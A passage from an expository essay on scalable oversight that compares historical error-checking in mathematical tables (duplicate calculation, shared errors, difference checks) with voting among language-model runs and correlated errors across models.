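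Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, get useful information from weak overseers without splitting the question. A difficult diagnosis may require knowledge from several branches of medicine, so that no single doctor can confirm the AI's answer. But a cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The researchers choose one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is correct. Usually it is not, and the reply rules out one option.

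If the AI chose that option, it was wrong. If it chose another, it may have been right or merely lucky. Call the AI's true accuracy A, and let q be the proportion of these questions on which it avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the K − 1 wrong options, and only one of them is the AI's choice. This gives

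q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If there are four options and the AI avoids the rejected one 90 per cent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent, and nobody has to know the right answers to calculate this.

A rejection gives less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more of them. Yin and colleagues calculate that 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections give as much information as one known answer, or nearly four in this example. The accuracy estimate also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. With four options, mistakes that shift q by one percentage point shift the estimate by three points.

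Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing sets of questions, including some from medicine and finance. They also used the estimates as a signal to automatically improve an AI system's performance. An overseer could use the method to decide how far to trust a system in general, but not to establish that a particular answer is right. The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, with a competent specialist for each, and the question about public transport has no such list.

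### Whether the split is the hard part

The main objection to factored cognition is that most of the difficulty lies in finding the right way to split a question. Production lines and computing offices can make splitting look easy because a planner has already worked out how to divide the task. Critics point out that companies still divide mental work badly, despite having strong financial reasons to do it efficiently.

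Splitting a real problem is hard partly because its pieces affect each other. An engineer with a faulty laser may do best to change the software, or to ask whether the customer really needs the feature causing the problem. A worker who knows only about the laser will miss both solutions. Small teams deal with this by talking constantly until everyone understands much of the project. Factored cognition deliberately keeps workers from building that shared understanding.

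The right questions may also become clear only late in the work. A chess player might study several lines of play before noticing that the opponent's bishop is dangerous in most of them. It makes sense to ask how to deal with the bishop only after that. Someone who thinks about a problem for years can go back and forth between questions and answers thousands of times, but a worker with 15 minutes can do so only a few times. Asking an assistant to find the best question may not help, because the assistant faces the same difficulty.

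Ought conceded some of this in 2018. One of its examples was understanding sentences in a language none of the workers know. Workers could try to build up the meaning from pairs of phrases, but Ought expected that finding out how to break up the task would be much harder than understanding the sentences. It was also unsure how a group could solve a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a student approaches with skills gained from the earlier exercises.

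Supporters reply that the experiments with people were far too small. Amplification is supposed to imitate trees with millions of workers or more, which might use strategies that a few dozen volunteers could not. This is possible, but a larger tree helps only if the work is split well, and large organisations are not known for dividing work better than small ones.

A more convincing reply is that workers can reuse good strategies. Each new member of a human team needs training, but an improvement to a model is available to all its copies. Ought planned to store what people did in each workspace and reuse it whenever the same situation came up. Even the relay volunteers began developing conventions, such as labelling their notes so that the next person knew what to skip. Blanch's worksheets and Find-Fix-Verify show that one good plan can support a lot of work, but somebody capable had to write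 each plan, and each suits only a certain kind of task.

Supporters also argue that failure in experiments with a few people does not refute the idealised version. They say the experimenters deliberately chose very hard tasks because success would have been strong evidence that the approach could work. This is a fair point, but if no experiment of an affordable size can count against the idea, experiments with people can't give much reason to believe it either.

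If a strong AI model can find a good way to split the question, it matters less that groups of people with 15 minutes each cannot. But a weak overseer still has to decide whether the parts the model chose settle the question. Judges in the film study sometimes failed at a small version of this task, even with only a handful of supporting points about a one-page review.

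## Checking by having two people do the same work

A person who cannot judge a piece of work can check it by having two people do it separately and comparing their answers. Comparing two columns of figures does not require knowing how to calculate them. Computing offices relied on this check from the early *Nautical Almanac* in the 1760s to Los Alamos in the 1940s.

### The comparer's routine

The two people who calculated each month of the *Almanac* took between three weeks and four months. They posted their tables to Nevil Maskelyne at Greenwich, who sent both sets to the comparer. Where the sets differed, the comparer wrote back with corrections. Croarken explains that the comparer also calculated some typical values independently to guard against systematic errors, which affect a whole run of results in the same way.

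Doing the calculations twice was expensive. Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards* reports that in 1773 John Edwards, whose wife Mary did nearly all of his calculating, earned £6 5s for each month of tables. At that rate, two sets of calculations for a month of tables cost £12 10s, before Maskelyne paid the comparer.

The moon's position needed a different arrangement. One person calculated it for noon each day and the other, whom Maskelyne called the "anti-computer", calculated it for midnight. The comparer merged the two lists and looked for breaks in the pattern. The merged list would zigzag between noon and midnight if only one person had used a faulty rule, but it could still look smooth if both had used the same faulty rule. Once the comparer was satisfied, the positions went back to the human computers, who used them to work out the angles that navigators needed.

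Maskelyne also compared the finished book each year with the French almanac, the *Connaissance des Temps*, and published corrections. The French list of corrections was usually longer than his.

De Prony's office produced two complete manuscripts of its tables, each more than 9,000 pages long. Roegel finds that the trained calculators and the workers who did the additions were each divided into two groups that worked separately. The mathematicians who chose the formulas probably were not divided this way. In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage says that the trained calculators compared the two sets of results. Roegel estimates that calculating some 400,000 values twice took about 8,000 days of labour, so half of that labour went to the check.

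### When the results differed

If two people's results disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. In 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were checking tables that two human computers had calculated separately for the Astronomical Society. Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation* that the discrepancies dismayed Babbage so much that he exclaimed, "I wish to god these calculations had been executed by steam".

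De Prony's two manuscripts agree almost everywhere, even in their mistakes and oddities. Roegel concludes that when two results differed, someone redid one of them until it matched the other. The manuscripts differ most in the logarithms of the numbers up to 10,000, which the office probably never compared properly.

Redoing a calculation until it matches another can spread a mistake instead of removing it. In one of the two manuscripts, a worker added 3,525 to 858,338 and wrote 862,863, which is 1,000 too high. Somebody corrected the figures up to the end of a page, but the next page still began with a number from the faulty calculation. That page begins with the same wrong number in the other manuscript, although the worker there had added correctly. The error affected twelve pages in both manuscripts. If the office had left the manuscripts different, a later reader could at least have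 seen that something was wrong.

A 1795 plan for checking the printed pages called for eight correctors in two groups of four. Each group would check two copies of a page against the two manuscripts, with the second group starting a day after the first. If the corrections on the four copies differed, the office would lock those copies away, print new ones and start again. This would have stopped the correctors from settling a disagreement by copying each other's corrections. Roegel does not know how much of the plan the office put into practice.

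### How many errors get through

Some simple arithmetic shows what duplicate calculation can do. Let *e* be the probability that a worker gets an entry wrong, and let *c* be the probability that two wrong answers are identical. If the workers' mistakes are independent, both get the entry wrong with probability *e* × *e*. The comparer misses the error only if their wrong answers also match, so the proportion of entries that pass wrongly is

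*c* × *e*².

Suppose, for illustration, that a table has 100,000 entries, *e* is 1/100 and *c* is 1/10. One worker would get 1,000 entries wrong. With two workers, only one wrong entry would pass the comparison. The comparer would have just under 2,000 disagreements to resolve, which is far less work than recalculating the whole table.

A value of 1/10 for *c* is probably too pessimistic for random slips. A slip that changes one digit of a ten-digit number can produce 90 different wrong numbers, so two random slips on the same entry would match only one time in 90.

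But some mistakes are not random. An entry may contain a trap, such as an ambiguous instruction or an unusual case that looks like an ordinary one, and both workers may fall into it. Let *q* be the probability that this happens. The proportion of entries that pass wrongly is now approximately

*q* + *c* × *e*².

If *q* is 1/10,000, about eleven wrong entries pass in every 100,000. Ten of them come from traps, although traps are a hundred times rarer than one worker's ordinary slips. Changing the arrangement gives these results:

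| Arrangement | Wrong entries that pass, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One worker, with traps | about 1,010 |
| Two workers, no traps | 1 |
| Two workers, with traps | 11 |
| Two workers who make half as many slips, with traps | 10.25 |
| Three workers who must all agree, with traps | just over 10 |
| Two workers, with half as many traps | 6 |

Having a second worker do the same work greatly reduces undetected errors. Nearly all the errors that remain are ones both workers make, so adding a third worker or hiring more careful ones helps very little. It is much more useful to remove whatever in the task leads workers to make the same mistake.

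The comparer can estimate *e* from the number of disagreements, but can't estimate the number of traps, because an entry that both workers got wrong in the same way looks exactly like one they both got right. Recalculating a few values helps only with some kinds of shared error. If a faulty rule spoils a whole column, the first value the comparer recalculates from that column will reveal it. But if ten isolated traps are scattered among 100,000 entries, a random sample of 1,000 entries will miss all of them about nine times out of ten. The comparer may also fall into the same trap as the workers.

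### The same wrong answer

Much of the historical evidence for shared errors comes from Dionysius Lardner's *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article in the *Edinburgh Review* that promoted Babbage's difference engine. Lardner had reasons to make the errors sound bad. Swade explains that the article grew out of popular lectures in the industrial cities of northern England. The hosts thought the subject was too hard for their audiences, so Lardner said less about the mathematics and more about the scandal of wrong tables. He also didn't account for the corrections users had made to tables over decades. His article is therefore better evidence that shared errors happened than of how common they were.

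According to Lardner, de Prony often found that three or more people working separately had returned the same wrong number. Lardner gives no examples and says only that he has "reason to know" this. De Prony's manuscripts contain matching mistakes, but we can't tell from them whether the workers made those mistakes independently, because workers who redid their sheets until the results matched would have left the same pattern.

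The case of the star chi Cephei is more convincing because Lardner names the people involved and cites the Astronomical Society's published *Memoirs*. Two people working separately calculated the star's right ascension, the equivalent of longitude in the sky, for the society's catalogue. Their answers agreed in every figure, but both were wrong. William Stratford, who later ran the *Nautical Almanac*, carefully compared and examined the catalogue but did not find the error.

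The astronomer Francis Baily then noticed something inconsistent about the entry and recalculated it, but got the same wrong answer. He went through his work again and discovered by accident that he had made the same mistake as the others.

Random slips are a very unlikely explanation, because with the illustrative numbers above, three people would independently arrive at the same wrong answer about once in 100 million entries. Something in the calculation much more likely misled all three. Baily's suspicion that the entry did not fit with something else eventually exposed the error. Another person's agreement would only have made the wrong entry look more reliable.

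### Thirteen tables and one source

Tables can also share errors because people copied them from one another. People preparing accurate logarithms for the national survey of Ireland compared several existing tables and found the same six errors in all of them. Lardner says that a wider search found these errors in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822. They were also in tables from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and in a Chinese set owned by the Royal Society that did not mention any source. The earliest table with the errors was Adriaan Vlacq's, published at Gouda in 1628.

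One of the errors probably happened in the printing shop. Two neighbouring logarithms in Vlacq's table should have ended in 35475 and 10836, but were printed with the endings 35875 and 10436. Lardner thinks that the 4 and the 8 came loose during printing and that the pressmen swapped them when putting them back.

Many later tables left out the last three digits but still contained the mistake. The correct digits, 35475, round to 35, but the wrong ones, 35875, round to 36. Likewise, 10836 rounds to 11, but 10436 rounds to 10. Lardner counts sixteen shortened tables with these wrong endings, though the misplaced digits appear in none of them.

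The thirteen London tables agreed on these six entries, but their agreement was no better evidence than Vlacq's table alone. Comparing related tables can still be useful if somebody has corrected one of them. Roegel notes that Babbage compiled his own logarithms from earlier tables, including Vlacq's. Babbage's table did not have the swapped digits, probably because he had checked it against one by Georg Vega that had the digits in the correct order.

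Copying and traps require different solutions. A fresh calculation would have exposed Vlacq's swapped digits at once, because someone recalculating the logarithms would have had no reason to swap them. But Baily did a fresh calculation for chi Cephei and got the same wrong answer.

People who calculate separately may still make the same errors if they look up figures in the same books. In his letter to Davy, Babbage says that a friend had corrected more than 500 errors in a copy of some French tables of the sun and moon. Babbage warns that "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors".

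Maskelyne sent the *Almanac*'s human computers the books and tables they were to use. After two of them copied each other's work, he tried to choose pairs who lived far apart, but both members of a pair could still repeat a misprint because they used the same books. According to Lardner, Baily found more than 500 errors in the tables of the sun and moon on which the *Almanac* had long depended.

The number of look-ups makes this worse. Suppose one figure in 10,000 in the reference books is wrong, and an *Almanac* entry needs twelve figures from them. About 120 entries in every 100,000 would then use at least one wrong figure, and both workers would use the same one. Some of these errors would be too small to matter, but random slips would let only one wrong entry in 100,000 through.

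### Using a different method

Lardner thought the most effective check was to have separate people do the same calculation, and that it became "still more decisive" if they used different methods. The second method may lack whatever misled the first worker. Gertrude Blanch found matching mistakes among people using the same technique, which supports this.

Professional table-makers came to treat independent checking as a general rule. In *Checking by Differences—I* (1950), J. C. P. Miller, who worked for a commercial computing firm in London, says that a check should be as independent as possible of the original calculation, in both its method and its figures. He adds that the check should be as simple as possible. These aims can conflict, because a second method may be harder than the first.

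Edward Sang's *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables* (1875) describes a table that followed Lardner's advice. The table gave the logarithms of all numbers up to 10,000 to 28 decimal places. Sang connected each prime number with two different sets of other primes, so that he could calculate its logarithm in two ways.

The prime 10,037 shows how this can work. The Mathematical Tables Project's method averages the logarithms of its neighbours, 10,036 and 10,038, whose prime factors are 2, 3, 7, 13, 193 and 239. Another way is to multiply 10,037 by three, which gives 30,111, and use the neighbours of that number:

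- 30,110 = 2 × 5 × 3,011
- 30,112 = 2⁵ × 941

The same averaging method, with a smaller correction, gives the logarithm of 30,111. Subtracting the logarithm of 3 gives the logarithm of 10,037. The two routes use mostly different primes, so a misprint in the logarithm of 193 or 941 affects only one of them.

Both routes use the logarithms of 2 and 3, but comparing their results can still reveal an error in one of these. Suppose the logarithm of 3 is two units too high in the last decimal place and the logarithms of all the other primes are right. The first route adds half of the error, so its answer is one unit too high. The second subtracts the whole error, so its answer is two units too low. The results disagree, although both workers used the same wrong number. If both routes had added the same multiple of the logarithm of 3, they would have agreed on a wrong answer.

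Using different methods has other limits. Somebody who understands the problem has to find two good plans and write instructions for both. The answers may also differ slightly even when nobody has made a mistake, because the methods round numbers at different points or leave out different small terms. This may have happened with de Prony's logarithms up to 10,000, where Roegel suggests that the two manuscripts may have used different formulas and that the discrepancies may be consistent with the accuracy the office wanted. When such differences appear, the comparer can't just match digits, and someone with some understanding of both methods has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

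A second method also cannot correct a mistake in the problem itself. If an astronomer records a star's position wrongly, two sound methods that start from that record will both give the wrong result. Lardner concluded that separate calculation could not guarantee accuracy, even when nobody had copied. He had an interest in this conclusion because he was promoting a machine, but chi Cephei shows that he was right.

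Croarken likewise thinks that repeating a calculation and comparing the results is not the most efficient or effective way to find errors, but that Maskelyne's system worked well because he trained his human computers carefully and had them check their own work before the comparer saw it. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) report in *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* that the work seems to have suffered after his death. The *Almanac*'s accuracy may therefore have depended as much on Maskelyne's supervision as on doing the calculations twice.

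## Checking by votes among runs of a language model

Having two people calculate each month of the *Nautical Almanac* doubled the wages. Repeating a small step with a language model, by contrast, costs very little, so an overseer can put the same question to several runs of a model and accept the answer that gets the most votes.

Long tasks need some correction of this kind because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step spoils the result, then *s* steps all succeed with probability

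*p*ˢ.

A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. Its chance of completing a million is practically zero. To have an even chance of completing a million, it could get only about one step in 1.4 million wrong.

A wrong entry in a mathematical table usually leaves the others intact. De Prony's columns of differences are a closer precedent, because a single slip could ruin the rest of the page.

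### One move per run

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used votes to get a small model through a very long puzzle. The puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In 2025, leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks increased.

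The researchers' system, called MAKER, gives every move to a new run of the model. The run receives the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and this procedure:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The run replies with a move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next run. No run has to read the thousands of earlier moves, and reading them would make it less reliable.

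Several runs answer each question, and the system accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. It throws away replies that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because these often came from runs whose reasoning had gone wrong. The error rate was roughly one in 1,000 for shorter replies, but about one in ten for those over 700 tokens. One run wrongly concluded that three different moves were legal, then kept repeating itself until it reached its length limit.

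Meyerson and colleagues first tried several models on small samples of steps. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, and required a lead of three votes, so each move took at least three runs and the whole task took more than three million. The system made every move correctly. The most expensive reasoning models would have cost more even with only one run per move and no mistakes.

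### Why a lead of three was enough

Suppose each run gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all the wrong runs give the same answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes divided among several answers would be easier to outvote.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*. If every right vote became a wrong one and every wrong vote a right one, the wrong answer would win by *k* instead. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its opposite. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences. It therefore gives the odds that the right answer wins, and the probability is

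*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 0.99, a lead of one vote gives odds of 99 to 1 that the winning answer is right. A lead of two gives 9,801 to 1, a lead of three gives 970,299 to 1, and a lead of four gives about 96 million to 1. Each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times longer for the same overall risk.

This is why the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If *d* is the acceptable risk of at least one mistake in the whole task, and is small, then the lead has to be about

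*k* = ln(*s*/*d*) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

rounded up. With *p* at 0.99 and a 5 per cent risk, *k* is 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion.

Voting works much less well when each run does a larger piece of the work, because two replies count as the same answer only if they match at every step. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, few runs would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a million-step task would cost more than 10,000 times as much if each run did 1,000 steps instead of one.

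### A supplied plan and a few stubborn steps

The formula assumes that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues made this condition easy to meet by choosing a puzzle with one correct move at each step and giving every run the procedure for finding it. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own summary of the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". Gertrude Blanch's worksheets also gave her human computers a procedure to follow.

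The researchers also ran a small test in which the model had to help plan how to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Some runs proposed ways of splitting the problem, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but long multiplication has well-known methods that the model could draw on, unlike a question such as which transport system a city should build.

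The formula also assumes that the runs make their mistakes independently. To test this, the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This result rules out a large overlap in errors but not a small one. If both runs failed on three steps in every 10,000, a sample of this size would still contain none of them about one time in twenty, and the full puzzle would contain about 300.

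In the full puzzle, separate runs sometimes made errors on the same step. If the runs had been independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher, especially when a program tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

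Step 10,241 took 18 votes. Disk 13 was alone on one peg, and another peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to disk 2 at the top. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some runs read the list of disks from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. They then wrote down the resulting position in two ways, so the system counted their votes as two separate answers.

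The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers collected more votes. But if most runs had misread the list in the same way, the system would have accepted an illegal move that a few lines of ordinary code could have caught.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had already tried to get reliable results from several unreliable workers. In N-version programming, different people write programs from the same description, and a computer accepts the output that most of the programs give. The method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

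*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

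Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. Two or more actually failed together 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

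About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, which suggests that similar training alone did not cause them. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other programs.

One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that ordinary testing finds individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, careful testing would improve the programs, but a larger proportion of their remaining faults would be shared.

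The count of 1,255 somewhat overstates how often a comparison would miss an error. Each program produced 241 results per case, and Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of them was wrong. Two programs that failed on the same case could therefore have given different results, which would have alerted anyone comparing them. The experiment also covered only one problem and fairly short programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless.

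Cost was another obstacle, since each extra version needed another programmer. Language models have removed much of that cost, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program.

### Different models, same wrong answer

Like runs of one model, models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42 per cent of their shared mistakes, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

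Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a low standard for comparison, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to careful people, and the answer key is sometimes at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 questions. It reports seven questions on which at least 36 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These cases were exceptional, and the key was right for most questions.

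Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models of similar ability from other developers. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so the trend does not arise simply because better models are both right more often. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty does not explain the trend either.

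Both studies of this trend date from the first half of 2025, so they cannot show whether it has continued in the latest models. If it has, it could be a serious problem for oversight, because although stronger models make fewer mistakes, another strong model may be more likely to miss the ones that remain.

### When more votes make things worse

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 10 per cent of them mislead the model. On the other 900, each run is right 90 per cent of the time. On the 100 misleading questions, each run is wrong 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer accepts the majority answer, the number of mistakes changes as follows:

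| Runs per question | Wrong on the 900 ordinary questions | Wrong on the 100 misleading questions | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 3 | 25 | 97 | 122 |
| 9 | about 1 | almost 100 | 101 |
| 25 | almost 0 | almost 100 | 100 |

Voting removes nearly all the random mistakes, but it also removes the few right answers to the misleading questions. Adding more runs after the ninth hardly improves the results.

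Requiring a bigger lead has the same effect. A lead of three gives the right answer odds of 729 to 1 on an ordinary question, but on a misleading question *p* is only 0.1, so the same formula gives those odds to the wrong answer.

The agreement can also make the overseer too confident. A single run is right 82 per cent of the time overall. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, an overseer who treated nine matching votes as independent would calculate odds of about 845,000 to 1 that the answer was right. The true odds are 9 to 1, because about a tenth of the unanimous answers come from misleading questions. The agreement over the star chi Cephei was misleading for the same reason.

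Unanimity should sometimes make an overseer more cautious. Suppose the runs were wrong on the misleading questions 99 per cent of the time instead of 90. All nine runs would then agree much more often on a misleading question than on an ordinary one. About a fifth of unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with a tenth of majority answers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) identifies the same danger in committees that approve or reject proposals, if the members' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

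Real questions do not fall neatly into ordinary and misleading ones, but more gradual forms of correlation also limit how far voting can reduce error. That paper calculates the error that would remain with an infinite number of voters, using correlations measured between open models from different families. If each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, voting would reduce the 20 per cent error rate to between about 4 and 18 per cent, depending on which correlation applies.

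Researchers can look for misleading questions by comparing votes with known answers. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar model, in which nine voters have one error rate normally and a different one during a shared failure. As in duplicate calculation, the votes alone do not reveal such a failure.

### Looking for different mistakes

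One remedy is to choose models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify such models without seeing how their developers built them. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program. If two sets of answers share many patterns, the program can store them together in much less space than separately. They corrected for how often each character appeared, so the comparison mainly reflected how the models arranged their text.

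They then checked how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The expected level of agreement allowed for options that other models also tended to choose. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict shared mistakes. The pairs most similar in meaning scored 0.141 and the least similar 0.139.

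Choosing models by their text patterns might therefore reduce the overlap by about half. Tieman and Markou measured existing pairs but did not test whether a group chosen this way would give more accurate votes.

Smaller changes may help less. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each run so that one unlucky phrase does not cause the same error in all of them, but they did not try this in the puzzle. It could help with a misread list, but probably not with something false the model has learned about the subject. In follow-up work on the missile programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent shared failures. Using a different method, like Edward Sang's second route to each logarithm, changes more of the work, but someone has to find a second method that works.

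Letting the models discuss their answers can make their errors overlap more. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares three models that only vote with three that debate the question first. The most consistent effect of debate was that the models agreed more often on wrong answers. The correctness of their answers also became more strongly correlated. If the correlation between each pair of voters is *r*, three voters are equivalent to roughly 3/(1 + 2*r*) independent ones, or 1.5 when *r* is 0.5.

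A separate model can also judge the answers. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41 per cent against 51 per cent).

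Kim and colleagues explain how this happens in their data. A judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates stronger models. Underrating stronger models is a particular problem when the judge is a weak overseer.

Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent. They gained more on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes, although this relationship was much weaker once the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy. Training on a weaker model's answers can therefore improve a stronger model, but it helps less when both lack the same knowledge.

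### Networks in which workers can abstain

Voting treats each question separately, but the parts of a real task often constrain each other. For example, if one step of a proof is wrong, a test of several steps together may fail. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) use these constraints to work out when a group of unreliable workers can still settle every part of a task.

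Their theory adapts the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which let a phone or computer recover missing parts of a message. They divide a task into claims that are either true or false. Some workers judge individual claims, and others check whether several claims are consistent with each other. A worker may abstain, a check may produce no result, and a message between workers may get lost. The other workers then try to deduce what is missing.

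One of their examples is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step wrongly rewrites 2*k* + 2*j* as 2(*k* + *j* + 1). Suppose the workers judging steps three and four both abstain, and a check covering just those two steps fails. At least one of the steps must be wrong, but nobody can tell which. If another check passes steps two and four together, step four must be right, so the mistake is in step three.

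Here, a passed check confirms every step it covers, while a failed check identifies the wrong step only if all the others are known to be right. Without the second check, the workers could not settle steps three and four however many messages they exchanged. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call such a group of claims a stopping set, and they prove that adding suitable cross-checks can remove small ones.

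For very large networks, the theory predicts what proportion of claims will stay unsettled. There is a threshold that depends on how often workers abstain, checks give no result and messages get lost. These problems are not interchangeable, so a designer with a limited budget may gain more from improving the checks than from hiring better workers, or the other way round.

The theory assumes that any answer a worker gives is correct. Blanch's adders came close to meeting this assumption when they passed along sheets with mixed colours. MAKER's rule for discarding long or badly formatted replies similarly turns some wrong answers into missing ones. But the runs that misread the list at step 10,241 gave short, well-formatted replies containing an illegal move. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's theory does not cover confident mistakes like these, or failures that several workers share.

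## Checking an answer against a rule it must obey

Having more people, or more runs of a model, do the same work cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Table-makers could also check a table without repeating the work. Its correct entries obey certain rules, and a comparer who knows a rule can look for entries that break it.

### One wrong cube

De Prony's workers built tables by adding up columns of differences. A difference check reverses this arithmetic. The comparer subtracts each entry in the finished table from the next, then does the same with the results.

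With the cubes of the numbers from 1 to 9, the third differences are all 6, so the fourth differences are all 0. Suppose a worker writes 126 for the cube of 5, when the right answer is 125:

| | Correct table | Table with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512, 729 | 1, 8, 27, 64, **126**, 216, 343, 512, 729 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169, 217 | 7, 19, 37, 62, 90, 127, 169, 217 |
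| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 48 | 12, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 48 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 3, 9, 5, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 |

Each fourth difference combines five neighbouring entries, multiplied by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1. The middle one in the correct table is

27 − (4 × 64) + (6 × 125) − (4 × 216) + 343 = 0.

An extra 1 in the cube of 5 adds 6 to this sum, subtracts 4 from the sums on either side, and adds 1 to the next sum beyond each of those.

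The comparer can tell from this pattern where the error is and how large it is, and so can correct the table without calculating any cubes. The 6 comes from the five entries centred on the cube of 5, so that is the wrong entry. Dividing the middle number by 6 gives the size of the error. If the worker had written 135, which is 10 too high, the fourth differences would have been 10, −40, 60, −40 and 10.

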